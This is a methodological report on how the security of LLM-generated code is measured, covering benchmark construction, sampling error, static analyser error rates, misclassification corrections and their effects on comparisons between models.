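# Statistical pitfalls in measuring the security of LLM-generated code

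## How the security of generated code is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write computer programs, and some of those programs contain faults that let an attacker read private data or take over a machine. Since 2021, researchers and security companies have tried to measure how often these faults occur. They give a model a set of coding problems, check the code it writes, and report a percentage. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), for example, reports an average "security pass rate" of 56%. People use these percentages to rank models or to recommend one way of instructing them over another.

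In this report, a *task* is one coding problem that a researcher gives to a model, and it may have several prompt wordings. An *output* is one piece of code that the model generates for a task. A *weakness* is a type of coding fault, and a *vulnerability* is an instance of one that an attacker can exploit. The non-profit MITRE catalogues weakness types by number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A *static analyser* is a program that looks for weaknesses in code without running it. The *flag rate* is the share of outputs in which the analyser reports at least one weakness. It is meant to estimate the *vulnerability rate*, which is the share of outputs that are in fact vulnerable.

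### From a task to a percentage

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) set a pattern that later studies have largely followed. It tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant released two months earlier that suggests code as a programmer types.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* started with MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and dropped seven, mostly because a single file of code isn't enough to judge them. For each of the other 18, the researchers prepared three short unfinished programs, called scenarios. They took some from the documentation of the study's analyser and some from MITRE's examples, and wrote the rest themselves. No scenario contained the weakness at first, but a naive but working completion could easily introduce it.

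One scenario concerns SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text and the program runs them. Copilot is given an unfinished web page for unsubscribing from a mailing list and has to write the code that deletes the user's email address from the database. If the code pastes the address straight into the database command, an attacker can send a command in place of an address. Passing the address separately prevents this because the database then treats it as plain data.

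The researchers asked Copilot for 25 suggestions per scenario. After a script repaired trivial errors such as missing brackets, they discarded duplicates and code that still would not compile. For the unsubscribe page, 12 outputs remained. The researchers then ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which builds a graph of a program's contents and structure and searches it for known fault patterns. CodeQL flagged 8 of the 12, a rate of 67% for this task.

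That verdict depends on several decisions. CodeQL checked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted, although many outputs had others as well. The researchers did not check whether the code did what the prompt asked. If Copilot assembled a dangerous database command but stopped before the line that would send it, they counted the output as safe. They also did not determine whether an attacker could exploit the weakness in a running system, so "vulnerable" here means only that the code contains the weakness. They used CodeQL for 57 scenarios and read the code themselves for 32 others that it could not handle.

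Tests can replace the analyser as the detector, with the rest of the chain unchanged. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, used the CWEval benchmark, which pairs every task with two tests. One checks that the code works, and the other checks that it does not show the target weakness.

Besides the 54 scenarios for the 18 weaknesses, Pearce and colleagues tried 17 variants of a single SQL task and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Their totals were as follows.

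| Part of the study | Scenarios | Outputs | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 | 44.0% |
| Variants of one SQL task | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% |
| Hardware weaknesses, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% |

The paper gives the overall share as 40.73%, which would be 688 outputs rather than 685. The difference is too small to affect the abstract's figure of "approximately 40%", which is correct.

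The overall vulnerability rate is an average over very different scenarios. In a scenario about redirecting visitors to an approved website, none of the 18 outputs was vulnerable, while in one about listing the contents of a directory that the user names, all 21 were. The 89 scenarios cover only 73 distinct tasks, and variants of one SQL task account for nearly a quarter of the outputs and therefore nearly a quarter of the average's weight. The average also weights all of Copilot's suggestions equally, although a hurried programmer is likely to accept the first. Pearce and colleagues therefore reported the top suggestion separately, and it was vulnerable in 39.33% of scenarios. This is close to the overall rate, but the two measures can differ on a single task. In one scenario where a crafted file name could reach files outside the permitted folder, only 5 of 23 outputs were vulnerable, but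 the top suggestion was one of them.

### Three kinds of claim

People draw three different claims from numbers like these, and the claims need different evidence.

A *rate for one model*, such as "40% of Copilot's code is vulnerable", is the most sensitive of them to measurement error, because every error in the chain affects it directly. The rate is too high if the tasks are unusually likely to elicit vulnerable code, and too low if the detector misses half of the vulnerabilities. Defending the figure requires showing that the tasks represent the code in question and knowing how often the detector misses vulnerabilities and how often it flags secure code.

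A comparison between models can still be valid despite some of these errors. For example, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), by Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, reported a fall from 36.54% to 27.25% between two versions of Copilot. If both models are tested on the same tasks with the same detector, a detector that reads too high may still rank them correctly, but only if its errors affect both models equally, which a study has to check. Any change in the tasks, the analyser or the counting rules between the two measurements can be mistaken for a change in the model.

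To measure a *difference between conditions*, researchers keep the model fixed and vary something else, usually the prompt. In the SQL variants, for example, 6 of Copilot's 25 outputs were vulnerable with the original prompt. When the researchers added a second, safe database function to the file, 0 of 18 were vulnerable. When they added an unsafe one instead, 17 of 18 were. Since the rest of the file stayed the same, the added function is a believable cause. Sternfeld and colleagues made much smaller changes and found that altering a single character of a prompt can turn a secure output into a vulnerable one. Neither comparison needs a realistic set of tasks to show that such an effect exists, but showing that a prompt makes code safer *in general* would require a realistic set rather than a single SQL task.

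Each claim is also about some population, the set of cases it is supposed to cover. The narrowest, *these tasks*, is what Copilot would write if given the same 89 scenarios again. A wider one, *tasks like these*, includes the many other small programs that a researcher could have written to invite the same weaknesses. The widest, *code in use*, is the code that developers accept and ship.

Published claims can easily extend results from the narrow population to the wide one. Pearce and colleagues called their scenarios artificial because each one targets a particular weakness and real code is messier, with much more context around it. The headline of their own university's news item, NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time*, omits this caveat. The 40% cannot be read as the share of all Copilot code that is vulnerable, because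 most programming does not consist of situations chosen because they invite security faults. That share could even be higher than 40%, since the researchers checked each output for only one weakness.

Researchers have to sample code from real projects to measure how secure generated code is in use. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, collected Copilot snippets from GitHub projects and checked each one for every weakness they could, rather than for a single target weakness. They said that this reflects "to some extent" what developers meet in practice. The qualification is fair, because the sample includes only snippets that developers had chosen to keep, in public projects, where the researchers could recognise them as Copilot's work. Pearce's study selected code differently, so a rate from one study neither confirms nor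 refutes a rate from the other.

### Chance error and systematic error

Copilot may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. A rate from 25 outputs would therefore come out a little differently each time somebody repeated the measurement, even if nothing about Copilot had changed. The *variance* of a measurement describes how widely the results of such repetitions scatter. The *standard error* expresses the scatter as a typical distance, in the same units as the result. For a share p among n independent outputs it is

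SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The original SQL prompt produced 6 vulnerable outputs out of 25, so p is 0.24 and the standard error is about 0.085.

The usual 95% *confidence interval* is a range from about two standard errors below the result to about two above it, here 7% to 41%. The "95%" means that if many researchers repeated the study and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This approximation is crude with only 25 outputs. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better, gives 11% to 43%. Both intervals include rates as different as one in eight and two in five.

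When two rates are compared, the *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were the same. In one variant of the SQL task, the researchers reworded a comment and the number of vulnerable outputs rose from 6 of 25 to 10 of 25, which they described as "significantly more vulnerabilities". Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.36, so a difference at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if both prompts had the same true rate. The rewording may still have had an effect, but these results don't establish one. By contrast, the comparison for the unsafe function, 17 of 18 against 6 of 25, gives a p-value below 0.00001.

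These calculations treat the outputs as independent draws, which is only roughly true of Copilot's distinct suggestions for one request. Pearce and colleagues warned that they might have too few samples per scenario to draw statistical conclusions. People often misread a p-value as the probability that two prompts are equally safe, and even a difference too small to matter can produce a tiny p-value.

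The standard error depends on the population the result is meant to describe. In the 54 C and Python scenarios, 44.0% of outputs were vulnerable. For repeated runs of those same scenarios, the published counts for each scenario give a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% interval of about 42% to 46%. For new scenarios of the same sort, the standard error is more than three times as large. The rates of the individual scenarios have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the standard error of their mean is 30/√54, or about 4.1 points. That mean is 45.8%, which differs slightly from 44.0% because it weights every scenario equally, and its 95% interval is about 38% to 54%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the scenarios come in groups of three that share a weakness and were not drawn at random. No interval can be computed for code in use, because the study did not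 sample any.

None of this covers *bias*, an error that pushes the result in the same direction every time. Counting unfinished code as safe lowers Pearce's rate. Any false alarms from CodeQL, which the researchers thought possible despite their spot checks, would raise it. Testing ten times as many outputs would cut the chance error to about a third but would not change either bias. A large study can therefore report a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

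### Which benchmarks and detectors researchers use now

Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023) built the *LLMSecEval* dataset from Pearce's 54 software scenarios of 2021. They took three working Copilot outputs for each scenario, 162 programs in all, and had OpenAI's Codex model describe each program in English. After removing the poor descriptions, they had 150 prompts, and they added a secure example solution for each. Up to three prompts come from the same scenario, so the dataset does not contain 150 separate problems. In addition, 85 of the prompts describe code that was vulnerable. Tony and colleagues removed explicit remarks about vulnerabilities, but a description of what the code does can still include the flaw. In their worked example, the prompt asks for a redirect that accepts "any URL that contains example.com". An attacker's address can contain that text too, so a model that follows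 the prompt literally writes the vulnerability.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed the papers published in leading software engineering journals and conferences in 2025 and found nine on the security or quality of generated code. LLMSecEval was the most common benchmark, used in four of the nine. Two used SecurityEval, a set of 130 Python prompts, and two used SWE-bench, which researchers tend to choose for studying code quality more than security. Six of the nine studied only Python. The review leaves out security conferences, where practices may differ.

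Four in nine is well below the level of use that *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) claims for LLMSecEval. The paper calls the dataset the "de facto standard benchmark" and says that all major studies use it, which allows direct comparison of their results. Its own experiment uses 26 of the 150 prompts, chosen to suit Python and the available analysers. Two studies that use different subsets of LLMSecEval have measured rates on different tasks, even though both name the same dataset.

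The studies' choice of detectors is just as concentrated. Five of the nine used CodeQL, four used Bandit (an analyser for Python) and three used SonarQube (a general code-quality tool), with some using more than one. In five of the nine, people also inspected code by hand. Comparing their findings with the tools' should show how far the tools can be trusted, but Firouzi and Ghafari found that authors "rarely explain how tool-based and human assessments differ in practice". They give three examples. Fu and colleagues had two reviewers inspect the code that the tools had flagged and reported how well the reviewers agreed with each other, but not how often they rejected the tools' findings. Tony and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on optimising prompts, said only that they had reviewed the warnings from CodeQL and Bandit and discarded the false ones. Gong and colleagues counted an output as vulnerable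 if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it.

These procedures would give different rates for the same code. Reviewing only the tools' warnings can lower the rate but not raise it, because it removes false alarms but cannot find vulnerabilities the tools missed. Accepting a warning from any source can only raise the rate, since it catches more vulnerabilities and keeps every false alarm. To allow for this, readers need to know how often the humans and the tools disagreed, and in which direction, as well as the final percentage.

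## How static analyser errors distort the measured vulnerability rate

A static analyser's search method partly determines how often it disagrees with a human reviewer. Most analysers either match the code against known patterns or trace how data moves through it. Both methods produce false positives (warnings about secure code) and false negatives (vulnerabilities that get no warning), but on different code.

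### Where the errors come from

A pattern rule compares code with a known dangerous shape. Bandit's *B608*, for example, looks for strings that resemble SQL commands and that the program assembles from parts. It flags them wherever the parts come from, so it flags this function:

```python
TABLES = {"2025": "orders_2025", "2026": "orders_2026"}

def count_orders(cursor, year):
    table = TABLES[year]
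    cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM " + table)
```

An attacker who controls `year` can only choose between two table names that the programmer wrote, and any other value stops the function with an error, so the warning is a false positive.

Data-flow analysis looks instead for a path from a *source*, where outside data enters the program, to a *sink*, an operation that such data could make dangerous. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes how CodeQL does this. It builds a graph of how values move through the program and also follows data that the program alters on the way: if x comes from an attacker and the program computes y = x + 1, then y is "tainted" as well. The rule for SQL injection, which GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* documents, needs user-provided data that reaches a database command without adequate cleaning. CodeQL should therefore pass the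 function above. It is also likely to pass this one:

```python
def find_orders(cursor, customer):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{customer}'"
    cursor.execute(query)
```

If a website calls this function with whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can inject commands. But nothing in these three lines marks `customer` as outside data, so CodeQL has no source to start from. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a programmer reported a similar case that Bandit had flagged and CodeQL had missed. CodeQL's maintainers answered that CodeQL counts a suspicious string as a vulnerability only if it contains user-controlled data and the program runs it. They added that CodeQL had no model of the pandas library, which the project used. They guessed that Bandit's looser approach gives "more results but probably also more false positives".

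Many benchmarks ask for a single function, and CodeQL can miss vulnerabilities in such code. According to GitHub, CodeQL's default setup treats remote network requests as the sources of tainted data, and a function that receives all its input through parameters contains no such request. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, show a generated function that passes a file name from its parameters straight to the command shell. They count it as command injection (CWE-78), but CodeQL did not flag it. Their label is disputable, since the task was to run a script that the caller supplies, but CodeQL would probably miss clearer cases too.

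Tracing data produces false positives as well. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), many of them arise because analysers often assume that every path through a program can run, so that they miss fewer real faults. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee looked for causes in more detail. They ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects with known vulnerabilities and reviewed 50 false positives from each of the ten rules that produced the most.

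In 36.6% of the 500 cases, CodeQL had missed a check that made the code safe. In the database server Apache Jena, for instance, a name from a web request reaches a command that deletes files, but the program first confirms that the name belongs to a registered dataset. Another 29.4% were in code that attackers cannot reach, such as tests and offline tools. In 27.6%, CodeQL was wrong about who controls a value or sees the result; one warning was about a file operation that only administrators can trigger. In the remaining 6.4%, CodeQL had analysed locks incorrectly or flagged operations that were not dangerous.

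The causes of these false alarms apply to generated code better than the percentages do. The percentages weight each rule equally, although one rule about log files produced about 60% of the false alarms. They also come from large projects, whereas single-function generated outputs will rarely include test suites or administrator checks.

The same study shows that an analyser can report many false positives and still miss most vulnerabilities. CodeQL found 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities that the ten rules covered. When Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the rules to suppress the patterns they had found in the false positives, they removed 409 of the 500 but also lost 7 of the 56 correct findings.

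### From error rates to the flag rate

Three quantities describe these errors. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of vulnerable outputs that the analyser flags. *Specificity* is the share of secure outputs that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are vulnerable. Calculating any of them requires a *reference label* for each output, a verdict that the study treats as the truth.

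Let p be the vulnerability rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. A share p of the outputs is vulnerable, and the analyser flags a fraction Se of those. The remaining 1 − p are secure, and it flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those by mistake. Adding the two gives

flag rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The flag rate equals the true vulnerability rate, p, only if the analyser makes no errors or happens to produce as many false positives as misses.

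Firouzi and Ghafari took 1,080 Python outputs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, ten per task, and two reviewers labelled them for the weakness that each task targets. The reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the outputs. CodeQL flagged 20%, and Semgrep, which relies mainly on patterns, flagged 40%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by a few.

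| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, flagged | 145 | 225 |
| Vulnerable, missed | 276 | 197 |
| Secure, flagged | 71 | 207 |
| Secure, not flagged | 588 | 451 |
| Sensitivity | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Semgrep's measured vulnerability rate of 40% is almost exactly right, but only because its about 207 false positives offset its about 197 misses. Nearly half of the outputs it flagged are secure, and it missed nearly half of the vulnerable ones. CodeQL misclassified fewer outputs, 347 compared with Semgrep's 404, but most of its errors were misses, so they did not cancel out and its measured rate was half the true one. A study that judged the tools by their measured rates would therefore choose Semgrep, even though it made more errors.

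Some of the 207 may not be errors. The reviewers labelled only the target weakness, but both tools often reported others, and nobody checked whether those reports were correct. If the flag rates include those reports, the true precision is higher than the table shows.

The paper also states that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the labels, but the precision and recall it reports imply about 68% and 63%. The differences are too large to come from rounding, and they change which tool is more accurate. Neither pair of figures is impressive, because a tool that never flagged anything would match 61% of the labels.

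Semgrep's false positives and false negatives balanced here only because about 40% of the outputs happened to be vulnerable. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 33% of outputs if 10% were vulnerable, and 47% if 70% were. These errors also make differences between models look smaller than they are. If one model writes vulnerable code 40% of the time and another 20%, Semgrep will report about 40% and 36%, even if its error rates are the same for both.

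Precision also changes with the vulnerability rate. Semgrep's precision of 0.52 would fall to 0.16 if 10% of the outputs were vulnerable, because there would be more secure code to flag by mistake and less vulnerable code to find.

Many studies check only the outputs that the tool flagged, which measures precision but not sensitivity. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a human expert reviewed flagged findings in generated projects and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's. Even high precision is not enough to convert a flag rate into a vulnerability rate, because multiplying the two gives only the share of outputs that the tool correctly flagged. For CodeQL in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, that is 0.20 × 0.67, or about 13%, when the true rate was 39%. Recovering the true rate also requires dividing by the sensitivity, which can be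 measured only by labelling outputs that the tool passed as well.

### Correcting the rate

Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive by solving the formula above for p. Grouping the terms that contain p gives

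flag rate = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p,

and therefore

p = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The numerator removes the false positives that the analyser would produce if all the code were secure. The denominator, called Youden's J, is how much the flag rate rises as p goes from 0 to 1.

For CodeQL, the correction gives (0.20 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.34 + 0.89 − 1), which is 0.09 / 0.23, or 39%. For Semgrep, it gives (0.40 + 0.69 − 1) / (0.54 + 0.69 − 1), which is also 0.09 / 0.23. Although Semgrep's flag rate is twice CodeQL's, the results necessarily match because the error rates come from the same labelled outputs that supplied the 39%. The correction becomes useful when a researcher labels a sample, estimates the error rates from it, and applies them to a larger set of similar, unlabelled outputs.

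Correcting a measured rate for the test's sensitivity and specificity is worthwhile even when the test is good. Edwards and colleagues apply this correction to an HIV test with a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 tested positive, a rate of 5.3%, and the corrected rate is 2.4%. When a condition is rare, even a few false positives per hundred healthy people can outnumber the true cases.

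J was 0.91 for the HIV test but only 0.23 for each analyser. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. The corrected rate would be 26% if CodeQL's specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.89, and 48% if it were 0.93.

Chance error grows in the same way. If the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, the standard error of the corrected rate is the standard error of the flag rate divided by J. For CodeQL on 1,080 independent outputs, the correction raises the standard error from 1.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Human labels for the same outputs would give a standard error of 1.5 points, and CodeQL would have to check nearly 14,000 outputs to match it. In practice, researchers also have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, which widens the interval further. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that when a language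 model is the detector, a small J makes the correction unstable and can widen the intervals sharply.

If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, J is zero and the correction fails. The analyser then flags vulnerable and secure outputs at the same rate, so the overall flag rate does not depend on p, and no formula can recover p from it. Rogan and Gladen argued that such a procedure should not count as a test.

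The correction can also give a rate below 0% or above 100%. Edwards and colleagues explain that this happens when no true rate could have produced the observed rate under the assumed error rates. One reason is that the error rates come from a sample that does not resemble the new data.

### Identical code, different analysers

Dai and colleagues tested four methods meant to make models write safer code, and ran three static analysers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, on the same outputs. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model further on secure and vulnerable examples. CodeGuard+ adds security hints to the prompt and steers the model's word choice as it writes. PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until an analyser finds nothing.

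Three static analysers gave very different results on the same code, which a model trained with SafeCoder generated for 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. CodeQL passed 98.8% of the outputs as secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%, so the share flagged ranged from about 1% to 35%. Part of the gap comes from which weaknesses the tools check for. Bearer reported weak or broken cryptography (CWE-327) 200 times, more than any tool reported any other weakness, whereas CodeQL's findings covered only a handful of weakness types.

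The tools also disagreed about which methods work. CodeQL passed nearly everything, with or without a security method, so it could hardly show an improvement. On a second benchmark, SecCodePLT+, PromSec appeared to make two models' code less secure when measured with Bearer but more secure when measured with Bandit. With the Mistral model on BigCodeBench, Bearer's scores fell under one method, CodeGuard+, while Bandit's fell under three. For GPT-4o on the same benchmark, PromSec raised the share of outputs that Bearer passed from 64.0% to 68.6%, but Bandit's share went from 74.8% to 74.5% and CodeQL's stayed at 99.0%. A paper that used only Bearer could therefore report a gain that would not appear with either of the other tools.

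Dai and colleagues checked a random sample of outputs by hand to find out which tool was right. They give the sample size as 44, but the published counts for every detector add up to 42 outputs, half of them vulnerable. All of these outputs came from Mistral trained with SVEN, on SecCodePLT+. The last column below shows what the flag rates for the SafeCoder outputs would be if corrected with the error rates from this sample.

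| Analyser | Vulnerable outputs flagged, of 21 | Secure outputs flagged, of 21 | Flag rate, SafeCoder outputs | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 1% | 13% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 35% | 43% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 25% | 329% |

The corrected rates are further apart than the flag rates, and one of them is impossible. J is between 0.05 and 0.14 for these analysers, so one output more or less in the hand-checked sample changes the result greatly. The error rates also come from a different model and benchmark. None of the three corrected rates is reliable enough to report as a vulnerability rate.

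Dai and colleagues also asked two large language models to judge the sample. Qwen2.5-72B caught 20 of the 21 vulnerable outputs but also flagged 18 of the 21 secure ones. Llama3.3-70B flagged all 42, so its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0 and its J is 0. It would look like the best detector in the study if sensitivity were the only measure.

### Error rates depend on the tasks

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep do not have a fixed sensitivity that one study could measure and others could reuse. The study compared Semgrep and Bandit flags on working programs from three Python benchmarks with a separate verdict on security: security tests for SecEvalPlus, real attacks on the running program for BaxBench, and an LLM judge for RiskyPy. The rows below are for one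 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The specificities follow from the other published figures.

| Benchmark | Programs | Vulnerable | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.08 |

Static analysers raise the fewest flags on the benchmark with the most vulnerable code. Their sensitivity ranges from 4% to 94% across benchmarks with the same tools and the same model, so most of the variation must come from the tasks and from how each benchmark defines "vulnerable".

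How a benchmark was built explains much of how static analysers perform on it. Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the code, so pattern rules cannot detect them. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a trial model's solution. High sensitivity is therefore almost guaranteed, but the tools also flagged 99 of the 115 secure programs. In BaxBench, the most frequent warning is about a server that accepts connections from any address, which the task requires so that the tests can reach the program. Semgrep matches the pattern correctly, but the warning is unrelated to whether the attacks succeed.

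On BaxBench, 38.6% of the flagged programs were vulnerable, compared with 41.0% of all working programs, so picking working programs at random would have found vulnerable ones slightly more often. On RiskyPy, 47.6% of the flagged programs were vulnerable, compared with 45.5% overall, so a flag gave little information there either, despite the sensitivity of 94%. On all three benchmarks, the sum of sensitivity and specificity is so close to 1 that the Rogan-Gladen correction would be useless.

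To correct a flag rate, a researcher therefore has to label some outputs from the same tasks. Firouzi and Ghafari's 0.34 for CodeQL applies to their 108 tasks, and there is little reason to expect the same value on other tasks.

### Combining several analysers

Because the tools find different things, Dai and colleagues recommend using more than one. Researchers who do so have to decide how to handle disagreements between the tools. They can count an output as vulnerable if any analyser flags it, if most do, or only if all do.

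Classifying an output as vulnerable when any of several analysers flags it can only raise sensitivity and lower specificity relative to using one of them alone. Requiring all of them to flag it has the opposite effect. Suppose that 40% of outputs are vulnerable, and that each of three analysers flags 40% of the vulnerable outputs and 10% of the secure ones, with independent errors. The measured vulnerability rate is 22% with any one tool, 48% if a single flag is enough, 16% if a majority must agree, and less than 3% if all three must agree.

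Under these assumptions, a majority vote improves sensitivity only if each tool catches more than half of the vulnerabilities. In this example, the vote catches 35%, fewer than any single tool does. Most of the analysers in the studies above caught less than half.

Real tools do not err independently. Firouzi and Ghafari also report a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.76 for outputs that both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged. The results for outputs that at least one tool flagged can be calculated from these and the earlier figures.

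| Rule | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 15% | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| CodeQL alone | 20% | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Semgrep alone | 40% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Either flags it | 45% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Of the vulnerable outputs, 30% were flagged by both Semgrep and CodeQL, and 58% by at least one. If the tools had caught vulnerabilities independently, those figures would have been 18% and 70%. Semgrep caught about 126 of the 145 vulnerabilities that CodeQL found, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep brings in about 18 more vulnerabilities, along with 31 more false positives. The sum of sensitivity and specificity stays between 1.21 and 1.24 for all four rules (Semgrep alone, CodeQL alone, either, and both). Combining these two tools therefore trades false negatives against false positives and does little to help distinguish vulnerable code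 from secure code.

*CASTLE* (2025), a benchmark for static analysers, found that combining two tools that detect largely the same weaknesses scores lower than using either alone, because the second tool adds false positives and few new findings. Combining tools that detect different weaknesses works better but can still miss many vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues count an output as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all pass it. In their hand-checked sample of 21 vulnerable outputs, the three tools caught 2, 9 and 3 respectively. Together they caught at most 14, so even this strict rule would have counted at least 7 vulnerable outputs as secure.

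Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share rules, because analysers that apply the same rule will raise the same false alarms and miss the same faults. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* argues that its findings must reflect the models and not a tool's errors, because CodeQL and Semgrep showed consistent patterns. This would be convincing if the two tools shared few rules. Lunghi and colleagues point out that another pair, Semgrep and Bandit, share rules for the most frequent patterns in their benchmarks, such as running text as code or reading XML with an unsafe parser, and that the two tools' flag rates on RiskyPy rise and fall together.

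## When analyser errors differ between the things compared

Studies that compare models with an imperfect analyser often rely on the argument that its errors cancel because every model's code goes through the same tool. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) make this argument explicitly in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, had three AI coding assistants write a function from each one's description, and ran the same analysers on all the versions. There were too many findings to check them all by hand, but Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms do not distort their comparisons because each rule raises them at the same rate for people and for each of the three assistants.

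They concede, as an exception, that a rule may be less precise on one group's coding style than on another's. They inspected a random selection of findings and saw no systematic errors, but did not estimate precision for each group. The argument also leaves out false negatives, which inspecting findings cannot reveal.

### What cancels and what does not

Suppose that an analyser has the same sensitivity and specificity on the outputs of two models, A and B, whose vulnerability rates are p_A and p_B. Writing the flag-rate formula once for each model and subtracting gives

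flag rate of A − flag rate of B = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p_A − p_B).

Only the constant 1 − Sp cancels. The true difference is still multiplied by Youden's J, which is below 1 for any imperfect tool, so the measured difference is too small. It keeps the right sign as long as J is positive. With the J of 0.23 that Semgrep had in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, a true difference of 20 points would be measured as 4.6 points. The same effect occurs in medical statistics. According to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, misclassifying a yes-or-no outcome equally in both treatment groups biases the estimated effect towards zero.

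Ratios shrink as well. In the earlier example, the two models' true rates of 40% and 20% have a ratio of 2, but their Semgrep flag rates have a ratio of only 1.13. So when the analyser's error rates are the same on both sides of a comparison, a study that finds a clear difference has probably understated it, and a study that finds none may have missed a real one because its tool was weak.

When the errors differ, two more terms appear. Writing F for the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, and J_B for the analyser's J on model B's outputs, the difference in flag rates is

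J_B × (p_A − p_B) + (Se_A − Se_B) × p_A + (F_A − F_B) × (1 − p_A).

The first term is the shrunken true difference. The other two come only from the analyser and can be large even when the models are equally secure. They outweigh the true difference more easily when the analyser is weak, because a small J shrinks that difference more. In the same example, if Semgrep wrongly flags 38% of the safer model's secure outputs and 31% of the other model's, the safer model's flag rate rises from 36% to 41%. The other model's rate is 40%, so the safer model is wrongly ranked as less secure.

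Unequal sensitivity can also bias a result in either direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated vaccine studies with no false positives. The estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high when sensitivity was 0.975 among the vaccinated and 0.925 among the unvaccinated, and 4% too low when the two values were swapped.

### A reversed ranking

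Lunghi and colleagues published analyser flag rates for several models alongside separate security verdicts, so their data show how differing analyser errors affect real comparisons. The table covers the working programs of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B. A positive gap means Qwen's rate is higher.

| Benchmark | Insecure, DeepSeek | Insecure, Qwen | Gap | Flagged, DeepSeek | Flagged, Qwen | Gap |
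|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 81.1% | +19.1 | 3.5% | 5.4% | +1.9 |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 61.2% | +20.2 | 34.3% | 37.3% | +3.0 |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 58.0% | +12.5 | 89.6% | 76.8% | −12.8 |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers caught only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs, depending on the model. They still ranked all three models correctly, but the models' rates of insecure code differed by up to 25 percentage points, while their flag rates differed by at most 2.4. The analysers flagged 33 of 729 programs, so a few different outputs could have changed the order. Judged by flag rates alone, Qwen and DeepSeek were about equally secure on BaxBench, but attacks succeeded 1.5 times as often against Qwen's programs as against DeepSeek's.

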